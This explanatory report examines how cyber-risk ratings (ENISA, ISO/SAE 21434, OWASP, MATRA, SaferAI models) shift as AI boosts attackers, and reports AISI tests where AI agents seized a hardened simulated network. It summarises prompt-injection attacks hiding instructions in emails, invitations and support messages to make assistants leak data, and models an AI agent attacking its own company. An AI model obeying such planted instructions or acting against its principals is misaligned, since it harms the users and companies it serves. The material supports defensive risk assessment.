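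ENISA defines an expert as someone who can turn a newly published paper into a working attack, or adapt a known attack to a new target. A proficient attacker can only follow detailed procedures and adjust settings as a manual describes. If a model can write the detailed procedure from the paper, a proficient attacker can carry out the attack without an expert.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents have reached this point for ordinary software. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) traces their progress from exploiting known flaws in April 2024 to finding new ones at scale and low cost in August 2025. Both tasks count as identification in ENISA's terms, because writing the first working exploit for a known flaw is part of creating the attack. *Certifying Ghosts* also points out that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, never treats AI as something attackers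 can use. A product's certificate reflects one point in time, so it can become outdated as attackers' tools improve.

ENISA's scale could help evaluators account for AI. Its equipment factor covers software and online services, so an AI model can count as equipment. The scale classes most equipment costing up to €10,000 as standard, which would presumably include an ordinary AI subscription. A model available only to approved users might count as bespoke, because that category includes equipment with controlled distribution. Either model would lower the expertise points, but a restricted one would also raise the equipment points, offsetting some of that reduction.

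The other feature is a cut-off for new kinds of attack. The time and expertise needed to develop one add points to the attack's score until the certification body decides they should no longer count. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), on which ENISA based its guidance, calls attacks past this point "mature". A security team could apply the same rule and stop counting development effort once a widely available model can develop that kind of attack.

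### A 13-point fall that had nothing to do with AI

In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, ud din and Ahmed (2026) found that ratings can also collapse for other reasons. They simulated a small electric car with a lane-keeping system, travelling at 20 km/h. The attacker can already read and change messages on the car's internal network, and falsifies only the car's distance from the centre of its lane.

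An abrupt false value would set off the car's intrusion detectors, so the attacker has to send values close to what the car would normally report. The attacker can work these out from confidential design data, but the new method uses a recording of normal driving instead. The attacker fits a regression that predicts the next value from recent ones, then sends the prediction plus an error that grows gradually. The controller steers to correct a deviation that doesn't exist, which pushes the car off course.

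The simulated car ended up 1.25 metres from its intended path, when 0.9 metres was enough to leave the lane. No detector raised an alarm on more than 2.4% of the samples taken during the attack, compared with 1% in normal driving. An attack based on full design data did about as well. The two received very different scores:

| Factor | With design data | With recorded driving only |
|---|---|---|
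| Elapsed time | 4 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 7 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 21 (low feasibility) | 8 (high feasibility) |

The researchers attribute the 13-point fall to removing the need for inside knowledge, but that factor accounts for only seven of the points. Alone, it would have brought the total to 14 and raised feasibility by one band, to medium. Lower scores for time and expertise raised it by a second band, because fitting a regression is a standard procedure that takes a proficient person less than a week.

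A new statistical method that runs on a laptop caused the change, and the attack did not use AI. Earlier researchers had used neural networks for a similar purpose, but they still needed access to the target's internal calculations to train the networks. A team that reviewed its ratings only when a new AI model came out would have missed this change.

The standard's scale also cannot rank the new attack, which the detectors miss, above four cruder attacks that they catch. The new attack's impact is severe, so its risk value rose from 3 to 5, the maximum. The cruder attacks, such as sending random values, already had a 5, although at least one detector flags each of them on 66% to 100% of samples.

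To separate them, ud din and Ahmed propose calculating risk as 1 + impact × feasibility × the share of samples that the best detector misses. The new attack then scores 4.91, and the other four score at most 2.35. This is a reasonable tiebreaker, but it assumes that an alarm prevents the harm, and a car can leave its lane within seconds, perhaps before anyone responds.

### Criticisms of the points

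Researchers had criticized the standard's scale before anyone applied it to AI. Breier and Hou report that Greiner and colleagues found its results inconsistent and often unrealistic, partly because analysts interpreted the "window of opportunity" factor very differently. Kamtam and colleagues objected that this factor fails to distinguish remote attacks from physical ones, and estimated it by simulation instead. Schröder and Breier studied attacks on machine-learning models in self-driving cars and concluded that a single value can't express the attacker's effort.

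Breier and Hou add that the score depends heavily on what attackers already know and who they are, not just on how well the device is built. In one of their examples, an attacker uses an electromagnetic pulse to make a control unit skip a check on its software. The first person to do this needs up to six months, expert skill and specialised equipment, which gives a total of 27, or very low feasibility. Someone following the published procedure needs a week, which gives a total of 11, or high feasibility.

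If the follower works in a garage and has the car for only a few days, the total is 15, which is rated medium. If a thief has to remove the unit and put it back unnoticed, the total is 21, which is rated low. The same attack on the same device can therefore receive any of the four ratings, and if its impact is major, its risk value ranges from 1 to 4.

ISO/SAE 21434 also doesn't distinguish between finding an attack and repeating it, as the smartcard guidance does. Breier and Hou recommend rating hardware attacks by the effort needed to repeat a known attack, because vehicles stay in use for well over a decade and methods spread in that time. They also advise giving a device no credit for resisting an attack until there is evidence that it does. In their view, rating an attack's feasibility as very low claims that the device strongly resists it, "whether or not anyone has checked it".

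Both rules seem useful beyond cars. If AI reduces the first attacker's work from months to days, a rating based on the follower's effort will change much less, because it doesn't depend on the first attacker's work being slow. The drawback is that the team will rate some attacks as easy for years before anyone carries them out.

The standard's other two rating methods are no better on this point. One uses only the attacker's location and the other uses CVSS metrics. Both rate every attack that needs physical access as very low feasibility, so connecting to an open debugging port gets the same rating as extracting a key from a hardened chip.

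### OWASP's skill factor

OWASP's Risk Rating Methodology, a general method for application security, scores the attackers directly. The team rates the skill of the most dangerous group it expects, from 1 (no technical skills) to 9 (security penetration skills). A higher skill score means a higher likelihood. Attack potential is scored the opposite way, because an attack that needs more skill is less feasible.

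The team then averages skill with seven other scores. Three describe the attackers' motive, opportunity and numbers. The other four cover how easy the flaw is to discover, how easy it is to exploit, how well known it is, and whether the company would detect an attack. Likelihood is low if the average is below 3, medium from 3 to just under 6, and high from 6.

In OWASP's worked example, the attacker's skill is scored 5 and the eight likelihood factors average 4.375, which rates as medium. Raising skill to 9 brings the average to only 4.875. The factors have equal weight, so even a change in skill from 1 to 9 moves the average by just one point, and a team that updated only that factor would often see no change in the rating. AI tools would probably affect other factors too. If skill rose to 9 and automated tools also raised ease of discovery from 3 to 9 and ease of exploit from 6 to 9, the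 average would be exactly 6, and the likelihood would become high.

OWASP's contributors have also disagreed about what the skill factor means. OWASP's *User contributions* (2018), a log of changes to its wiki, records an edit in May that gave the least skill a 9 and the most skill a 1. On the method's discussion page (OWASP, 2018), an editor asked people to stop the "edit war" and explained that the factor describes the attackers a company expects, not the skill an attack needs.

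The contributor who had reversed the numbers replied that an attack simple enough for a baby to carry out should be rated highly likely, but the original numbers give an unskilled attacker a score of only 1. The first editor answered that a separate factor, ease of exploit, covers this. That seems right, because the method would otherwise count ease twice and leave out who the attackers are. OWASP now warns readers about the long debate and no longer accepts changes to the skill factor.

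This confusion matters more as AI improves. Suppose a team reads the factor as the skill an attack needs but keeps OWASP's published scores. An attack that needs penetration skills scores 9. Once AI lets anyone carry it out, the team changes the score to 1, which lowers the likelihood when it should rise. Secure Ideas describes the factor as the skill "required" and tells teams to review threats they downgraded for needing a 5 or 6. On OWASP's published scale, a 5 or 6 would have raised the likelihood compared with a threat that needed less skill.

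A change can still show in an average. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) adapted the factors in ISO/SAE 21434 to Google's Gemini assistants. They averaged six scores from 0 to 3, with higher numbers for easier attacks, and divided the range of averages into bands 0.6 points wide. They argue that the industry had underrated attacks on such assistants because it assumed attackers needed expertise in machine learning, clusters of costly processors and inside knowledge of the model. They demonstrated attacks by hiding instructions in emails, calendar invitations and shared documents.

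If attackers need only basic computer skills, a laptop and the victim's email address, each of the three assumptions was two points too strict. Correcting one raises the average by a third of a point, and correcting all three raises it by a full point, which moves the rating up by at least one band unless it is already at the top. Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high risk or worse. They estimated that defences could reduce the risk to medium or lower, and Google has since deployed several. In this case, the old ratings had overstated what the attacks required from the start, and the attackers had not improved.

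### Working a reversal in MATRA

The clearest way to see an order reverse is to use a method that sets the attacker's capability against the skill an attack needs. Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, propose one for AI agents, based on NIST's risk assessment handbook. It rates each attack in three steps, using lookup tables:

1. *Capability fit* compares the attacker with the attack. It is High if the attacker's capability at least matches the skill needed, Moderate if it is one level short, and Low if it is two levels short.
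2. The team combines this with *residual success*, the chance that the attack gets past existing defences, to find the likelihood.
3. Likelihood and impact together give a risk score from 1 to 9.

Take two threats to the software company, both with High impact. In threat A, a stranger plants instructions in a bug report for the coding agent to follow. This needs little skill, but suppose the company has good defences against it, so residual success is Low. Threat B is the secret flaw in the build server. It needs great skill, and the defences are weaker, so residual success is Moderate. MATRA's tables give these results:

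| Attacker's capability | A: fit, likelihood and risk | B: fit, likelihood and risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High, Moderate, 6 | Low, Low, 3 |
| Moderate | High, Moderate, 6 | Moderate, Moderate, 6 |
| High | High, Moderate, 6 | High, High, 9 |

Against weak attackers, A ranks first. The threats tie when the attacker improves by one level, and B ranks first after a second improvement. A's score never changes because even the weakest attacker has all the skill A requires, and the company's defences are what hold that attacker back. If B had only Moderate impact, it would score 2, 4 and 6 at the three levels, so it would catch up with A but not pass it.

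In the paper's case study, a developer's AI agent reads customer support emails, and a malicious customer hides instructions in one of them to steal other customers' records. The customer has low capability, but the risk is already 9, the highest score. A more capable attacker couldn't raise it, so a team that looked only for rising scores would see no change.

Van hamme and colleagues reduce this risk to 3 by limiting who the agent can email and by removing suspicious links from its messages. That score holds only for a customer with low capability. With High impact, a risk of 3 means Low likelihood, and in MATRA's tables the likelihood for an attacker with High capability is never below Moderate. If AI gave the customer an expert's ability, the risk with the same defences would therefore be at least 6. This change would not be visible in a ranking that lists only the score after defences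 and leaves out the attacker's assumed capability.

The score also depends on which part of the attack becomes easier. The customer has to manipulate the agent and then get the data out. MATRA bases the likelihood of each goal on its easiest method, and the likelihood of the whole attack on the harder goal. Once the defences are in place, getting the data out is the harder goal, so better tools for manipulating the agent with deceptive emails would not change the score.

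These results depend on experts' judgements, recorded on three-level scales. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that data from attack tests could improve the ratings. The tables show that an order can reverse, but the point at which B passes A depends partly on where the researchers set the boundaries between levels.

### When the order changes

The same pattern appears without lookup tables. For each threat:

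risk = chance of an attempt × chance of success at capability *c* × impact

Here *c* is the attacker's capability, and the chance of an attempt includes the chance of getting access. In the following example, the numbers are invented and someone is certain to attempt both attacks. Threat A has an impact of 2 and threat B an impact of 10.

| Attacker's capability | A: success and risk | B: success and risk |
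|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.60, 1.2 | 0.05, 0.5 |
| Moderate | 0.60, 1.2 | 0.12, 1.2 |
| High | 0.60, 1.2 | 0.40, 4.0 |

B ranks above A when the ratio of B's chance of success to A's exceeds A's attempt × impact divided by B's attempt × impact. In this example, that threshold is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. The ratio is 0.08 at the lowest capability, reaches 0.2 at moderate capability and rises to 0.67 at the highest. If attackers attempted B a quarter as often as A, the threshold would be 0.8, and B would rank below A even at the highest capability.

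As capability grows, a pair of threats can go one of three ways:

- **Both rise together.** If AI multiplies both chances of success by the same amount, the order stays the same. This can't continue indefinitely, because no chance can exceed 1. A's 0.60 can't even double.
- **They tie at the top.** On a scale with a maximum, a rising threat can draw level with one that has no room to rise, as happened with the attacks on the simulated car. The risks may still differ, but the ratings no longer show it.
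- **The order crosses.** This is most likely when the lower-ranked threat has a large impact and a lack of skill is the main thing holding attackers back.

If AI agents became capable enough to make every attack succeed, threats would rank only by how often they are attempted and their impact. A team can find the threats that could rise furthest by setting every chance of success to 1 and comparing the resulting ranking with the current one. This method overstates the effect of AI on attacks limited by something other than skill, such as the need for physical access.

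Rankings on points scales can reverse in the same way. Suppose one route into the company needs no skill, but requires a confidential document (7 points) and a rare maintenance session (10 points). It scores 17 on the car standard's scale, which makes it easier than the build-server attack at 23. If AI removed all the points for time and expertise, this route would still score 17, but the build-server attack would fall to 0.

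Some rankings are less likely to reverse. Breier and Hou say one route "dominates" another if it can do at least as much damage and is no harder on any of the five factors. If AI removed the time and expertise points from both routes, the dominating route would still be at least as easy, because the other three factors wouldn't change. The order could reverse only if AI helped more with the dominated route.

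The chance of success at a given capability is difficult to estimate. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats the attacker's capability as the most important and "least settled" input to its model of cyberattacks. It uses illustrative values for now, and proposes eventually estimating capability from the tests that developers and governments run on leading AI models. Even with a good estimate of capability, a team would still need to work out how likely such an attacker is to succeed against its own defences.

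MATRA treats the chance of an attempt as a yes-or-no question. The team first removes attackers who lack a credible motive or a way in, then scores the rest on capability. If AI makes an intrusion easy enough to interest a removed attacker, the ranking won't change until the team repeats the first step. Dropping threats under NIST's handbook has the same drawback.

### When the agent is the attacker

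Human attackers are usually more likely to attempt an attack when it is more likely to succeed. An agent that acts against its own company may not follow this pattern, because how likely it is to attempt an attack could depend on its training, instructions and situation.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent attempts a harmful action in one task out of 1,000 and succeeds in 5% of those attempts. Over 10,000 tasks, the company can expect 0.5 successful harmful actions. A new model succeeds 40% of the time. If it tries as often as the old one, the expected number rises to 4. If better training has cut attempts to one in 10,000 tasks, the number falls to 0.4, even though the new model is eight times as likely to succeed per attempt. If attempts have instead risen to one in 100 tasks, the number is 40. The capability test would give the same result in all three cases, so the team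 needs to measure propensity separately.

MATRA doesn't have a place for this calculation. For harm without an outside attacker, the team enters a single likelihood, and capability doesn't apply. In the researchers' example, a developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, but the agent drops the word "unpaid" and cancels the paid ones too. The likelihood is Moderate and the impact is High, which gives a risk of 6. The impact is High because MATRA uses the worst rating from any source of harm. The researchers rated the impact of accidental damage to the database as Moderate, and with that rating the risk would be 4.

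A more capable agent should damage a company's database by mistake less often, but it would also be more likely to succeed if it tried to damage the database deliberately. One risk can fall while the other rises when the company installs a new model, so they need separate rows in the ranking.

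## Expert estimates of risk at different levels of AI capability

The reversals in the previous section depended on invented figures for how much AI improves an attacker's chances. In December 2025, researchers led by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published a way to estimate such figures and tried it on cyberattacks. The results are rough, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The method is still useful for ranking threats because it separates the different ways AI could raise a risk.

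*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps: choose scenarios, break each one into parts, estimate the yearly loss without AI, pick measures of AI capability, ask experts how capability changes each part, and combine the answers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies these steps to nine kinds of attack.

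### Estimating the loss without AI

A scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method of attack. For attackers, the researchers used five levels of operational capacity (OC) that Nevo and colleagues devised in a 2024 report for RAND, a US research institute:

- OC1 is an amateur with several days and up to $1,000.
- OC2 is one to three people with about $10,000.
- OC3 is about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to $1 million, and attack infrastructure they already own.
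- OC4 is a leading institution with cyber capabilities, such as a state hacking unit.
- OC5 is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

RAND's levels describe operations, and Murray and colleagues assign each attacker to the highest level of operation it could carry out. Each level combines skill with money, staff and preparation, so a powerful AI model alone doesn't make an amateur an OC3 attacker. The amateur might gain a professional's skill but would still lack the $1 million and the infrastructure that OC3 requires.

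The researchers chose nine scenarios from hundreds of possible combinations of attacker, target and method. They favoured attacks that were already common and left out those where they expected AI to add little. They also removed unrealistic pairings, such as OC1 attackers against critical infrastructure. This kept the work manageable, but the nine scenarios can't be used to estimate how many threats AI leaves unchanged, or to study what happens when AI makes one of the excluded pairings realistic.

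For each scenario, the researchers estimated four factors:

yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

Their most detailed example is ransomware against firms with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers are OC3 groups that rent ransomware from its developers, steal and encrypt a firm's data, and demand payment. To estimate the number of these groups, the researchers started with about 700 ransomware renters worldwide. They assumed that 200 of these were ten-person groups, that 80 of those attacked firms of this size, and that 32 of those both stole and encrypted data. About 10 of the 32 would get in through a flaw in a public-facing system. Allowing for uncertainty in each assumption, the number could be anywhere from 1 to 40.

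They estimated that each group makes 200 attempts a year. For the chance of success, they used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics. They assumed that an attack fails if any necessary tactic fails, so the probabilities multiply. The hardest steps are running malicious code (50%), getting in (60%), moving through the network (65%) and gaining higher privileges (70%). Five easier steps bring the overall chance down to 6.4%. A successful attack costs about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery, so the yearly loss is:

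10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million

An expert reviewed each of these baselines. To check whether such reviews catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues gave one reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, although they tested only one person.

### Linking benchmark scores to attacks

The researchers then needed a measure of AI capability that would still work for future models. They chose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because these are cheap to run on each new model. They reviewed more than 20 and selected Cybench, which has 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real vulnerabilities that people had reported for rewards. The SaferAI team ranked 47 of BountyBench's tasks by difficulty.

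Experts estimated what each factor's value would be if the attackers had full access to an AI model that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again. The ransomware scenario had ten factors and five difficulty levels, so each expert made 50 estimates per round.

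Nine of the 43 specialists the researchers approached took part, and they covered only the ransomware scenario for small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts with different professional profiles, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert then checked the model's answers for implausible values.

Some links between benchmarks and factors are weak. The researchers tied the size of the ransom to Cybench because its cryptography tasks might indicate how well an attacker can encrypt data. They acknowledge that the ransom's size may have little to do with either benchmark. Several human experts also found it hard to judge from a security puzzle whether AI would help criminals negotiate.

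The researchers also used an approximation to place a real AI model on the difficulty scale. The best available BountyBench result came from an OpenAI agent that found five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. These ranks add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the researchers treated the agent as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and no others. In fact, it found three much harder flaws and missed 12 of the easiest 14.

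### Combining the answers by simulation

The final step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which uses repeated random draws to estimate the range of possible yearly losses. The simulation picks an expert at random, draws one value for each factor from the range that expert considered plausible, and combines the values into a yearly loss. It does this 100,000 times. Because each repetition uses only one expert's ranges, an expert who is pessimistic about every factor produces some very high losses, and these stay in the results instead of being averaged with other experts' estimates.

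The table gives the most likely values for some of the factors in the small-firm ransomware scenario. The last two columns come from simulated experts. "Saturated" means that the AI model can reliably solve all the tasks in both benchmarks.

| Factor | Without AI | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that has saturated both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
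| Chance of getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Chance of running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Chance of gaining higher privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Chance of moving through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Recovery cost per attack | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

No factor changes much, but the small increases multiply, so the most likely total rises from $103 million a year with the AI of October 2025 to $196 million a year at saturation.

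The first of these totals is almost the same as the $102 million estimated without AI, but they aren't comparable because the researchers got the $102 million by multiplying best guesses and these totals by simulation. Multiplying the most likely values for all the factors gives roughly $260 million for October 2025 and $590 million at saturation. The simulated figures are lower because many of the ranges are wide and lopsided. When such ranges are multiplied, the most common total can be well below the product of the most common values, while a few enormous totals pull up the average.

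The uncertainty is much larger than the effect of better AI. For October 2025, 90% of simulated totals fall between $9 million and $1.7 billion, a range of about 200 to 1. Going from that level to saturation roughly doubles the most likely total. Some of the uncertainty, such as how many groups existed initially, is common to both levels, so the estimated increase may be more reliable than either total. A security team that used a single figure from this study in its ranking would still be claiming far more precision than the experts did.

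### Human and simulated experts

Human and simulated experts can be compared only on the small-firm ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the cost of an attack, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply too, and in some cases the humans expected an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did.

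It isn't clear which group was closer to the truth. The human experts disagreed most about quantities, and those disagreements grew as the AI became more capable. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the value without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. The simulated experts agreed with each other more, but all five were the same AI model. They also sometimes expected less help from an AI model that could solve harder tasks, even though the instructions said it could solve all the easier ones too.

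The main problem for a threat ranking is that the gap between simulated and human experts is uneven. They differed mainly on quantities, so the simulated experts may understate threats that grow because more people attack, compared with threats that grow because each attack works more often. The researchers suggest that their findings can help prioritise risks even if the exact numbers can't be trusted, but that seems too optimistic for comparisons between scenarios where AI helps in different ways.

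### Which of the nine threats grew

At the capability of October 2025, the estimated risk was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios:

| Attack and target | Attacker | Change in risk compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud, smaller organisations | OC1 | Largest increase |
| Data theft with purchased passwords | OC2 | Increase |
| Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | OC2 | Increase |
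| Flooding a company's services with traffic | OC3 | Increase |
| Ransomware, small firms | OC3 | Increase |
| Ransomware, large firms | OC3 | Decrease |
| Sabotage, small electricity network | OC4 | Increase |
| Sabotage, large electricity network | OC4 | Increase |
| Espionage, weapons manufacturer | OC5 | Decrease |

Murray and colleagues chart the yearly loss for each of the nine scenarios but don't rank the scenarios by loss. Phishing increased by the largest multiple, so it must have risen relative to all the others. A threat that started just behind espionage or large-firm ransomware might also have overtaken that scenario. Whether any two threats changed places depends on how far apart they started.

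The two decreases are probably partly a side effect of the method. The simulated experts' stated reason was that the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which can lower an average even if the best guess stays the same.

For quantities, the researchers calculate the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. Suppose the baseline for the number of attackers has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 40, which gives an average of 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the average falls to 10. The estimated risk then drops by about a quarter, even though the most likely number of attackers hasn't changed. The same thing can happen to several factors at once, so a team that compares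 an old estimate with a new one should check whether the most likely value has changed or only the range.

At saturation, the estimated risks were significantly higher again. In the scenario where attackers sabotage a large electricity network, the simulated experts thought that current AI gave little help with sophisticated exploits, but that a model able to solve the hardest tasks could probably produce them for real attacks. A threat can therefore stay stable through several generations of AI and then rise sharply when a model can do the step that was holding attackers back.

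Depending on the scenario, the growth came mainly from AI bringing in more attackers, making attacks more likely to succeed or making them more costly for victims. An increase in attempts per attacker was never the main cause, because the simulated experts thought extra attacks would raise the risk of getting caught and require more infrastructure.

### Does AI mainly help novices?

Murray and colleagues found the largest increase in risk for the least skilled attacker, but otherwise found no clear relationship between an attacker's level and the increase in risk. They also found no strong relationship when they looked only at the chance of success. These results give a team little reason to raise its ratings only for simple attacks on the assumption that AI helps experts less because they already know what they are doing.

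This is a reason to doubt the rule, but it doesn't show that skill is irrelevant. Each level of attacker had its own targets and methods, and phishing was the only OC1 scenario. Phishing may have increased most because language models are good at writing emails, in which case a skilled group that used phishing would benefit too. To isolate the effect of skill, the researchers would have had to assign the same attack to attackers at several levels.

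They tested whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger targets by pairing a small and a large target for both ransomware and sabotage. They found little sign of this for ransomware, where more groups attacked small firms but the number attacking large ones hardly changed. For sabotage, the number of attackers grew faster against large electricity networks, while successful attacks grew faster against small ones.

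The human experts' discussion suggests why skill alone is a poor guide. Some pointed out that the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation isn't technical. LockBit, once the largest, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin, for example. Others thought AI could help the weaker OC3 groups catch up, but that this might matter less than it seemed because a few strong groups carry out most attacks. They noted that eight sellers account for 80% of the listings for stolen network access.

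It is therefore safer for a team to ask what is stopping attackers now for each threat. If the obstacle is a lack of money, a lack of trust among criminals, or a victim's offline backups, a more capable AI model may change little, whoever the attacker is.

### Capability scores without data on adoption

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, objected that a capability score is weak evidence of risk without data on whether attackers adopt AI and how much harm results. Both SaferAI papers cite this objection, and Swanda co-authored the cyber study.

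The method partly addresses this concern. The benchmark score is only one input to an estimate of yearly losses in dollars, which also depends on who attacks, how often and at what cost. Anyone who disagrees with the estimate can point to the factor they think is wrong. The figures for harm without AI also come from real data, such as surveys of what companies paid to recover.

On adoption, the method replaces the missing data with an assumption. The estimates apply to a world in which every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI and has got past any safeguards. The effect on risk if only some attackers do so is simple to calculate. If AI multiplies the risk by *U* when everyone uses it, and a share *a* of otherwise similar attackers does, then:

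actual multiple = 1 + *a* × (*U* − 1)

The share of attackers who use AI can decide which threat ranks higher, even when everyone agrees on what the AI model can do. In an invented example, two threats each cost a company $100,000 a year without AI. If all attackers used AI, losses would triple to $300,000 for the first threat and rise fivefold to $500,000 for the second, so the second would rank higher. But if 80% of attackers used AI for the first and only 20% for the second, the losses would be $260,000 and $180,000, and the first would rank higher. Murray and colleagues propose adding a factor for whether attackers can get unrestricted access to a model, which would partly account for adoption.

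The method also leaves out how people react. A critic argued that a very profitable attack would attract many more attackers, while heavy losses would make defenders improve their security. He was commenting on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the team's summary of its work, posted on the forum LessWrong. He thought it would be more accurate to describe the AI model to experts and ask them directly for the total loss, since they could take such effects into account. He added that if experts agree on the parts but disagree on the total, multiplying the parts merely hides the disagreement.

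The team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that with a broad question each might imagine a different scenario. It also cited older research in which breaking a question down improved the estimates. But it agreed that the biggest drawback of its models was probably that they are fixed, and it hopes to try both approaches and compare them. Meanwhile, a security team could make the same comparison for its own ranking with little effort by estimating each total directly before multiplying the factors. A large difference between the two totals would show where to look for a missing consideration.

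### When the benchmarks run out

The method works only while AI models still fail some of the tasks, because a benchmark that every leading model has solved can't distinguish between them. In 2025, models were already moving toward solving all of Cybench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February, solved about 20% of the tasks, and by the autumn Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 that Anthropic ran. Models seemed further from solving all of BountyBench, where the best result was 12.5%, but nobody had updated its public results for newer models. The researchers thought their October 2025 estimates were probably too low for this reason.

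OpenAI has since given GPT-6 Astra a Critical rating for cybersecurity, so the saturated estimates probably fit the present better than the October 2025 ones. They may still be too low, because they describe a model that can solve the hardest benchmark task but nothing harder. A much more capable model would get the same maximum score, and therefore the same risk estimate. The critic on LessWrong already doubted that benchmark scores revealed much about the likely impact of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026.

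Switching to harder tests would restore the scale, but experts would have to re-estimate every factor, which takes weeks or months. The team is working on adding other evidence, including simulated company networks and records of real incidents.

Data on real attacks could test the existing estimates. Murray and colleagues say that one of their OC3 models predicts that ransomware attacks per group will rise substantially once AI saturates BountyBench, enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice. The simulated experts' most likely figure for small firms rises only from 200 attempts a year to 250. That increase would be hard to detect in such patchy data, so the prediction presumably rests on higher estimates than the simulated experts gave. If AI models saturate the benchmark and attacks per group stay flat, the team would have reason to revise its estimate of attacks per group.

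## Controlled tests of what AI agents can attack

The experts in the SaferAI studies had to guess how benchmark scores would translate into successful attacks. Some newer tests require less guessing because the AI agents attack a whole company network or a widely used browser. The results depend on what the tester lets the agent reach, how much it can spend and who defends the target, so a team that wants to re-rate a threat needs to know those conditions as well as the score.

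### A hardened network with no planted weakness

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, published results from its hardest simulated network on 1 December 2026. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI wanted to see whether a model could find and exploit a route through a company network when the designers had not deliberately left one.

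The network, called Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The corporate, management and research systems are separate. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, and the machines run endpoint protection software, which detects and blocks malicious activity.

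Each agent started with a computer on the network but no login for the company's systems. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave it no further guidance. The run counts in the table come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
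| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (an older model) | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive wrote that the institute had expected it to hold out for much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but its true success rate could be lower, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in all 12. All three models faced the same network, so the two newer ones didn't do better because of an easier target.

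The conditions favoured the agents in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' misuse safeguards and turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation. No human or AI was monitoring alerts or responding to them. A mistake in the router's settings also let the agents reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The test is therefore weak evidence of how hard it would be to get in from the internet.

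Other differences probably made the network harder to attack than a real one. It had no employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that real companies accumulate. It also had no cloud services, which AISI calls unusual today, but it isn't clear whether that made the network easier or harder to attack.

The NCSC responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. That seems right despite the caveats, because teams can no longer safely assume that only experts could get through a carefully configured network. The test is not evidence against the assumption that someone would notice the intruder.

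### What changed since April

Eight months earlier, the best result was on a much easier target. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16. The network had no defenders or defensive software, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls it "small, weakly defended".

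The two results show that an agent no longer needs a planted weakness to take over a simulated company. They don't measure the speed of progress precisely, because AISI used different networks and has not reported testing Mythos Preview on Zero Energy.

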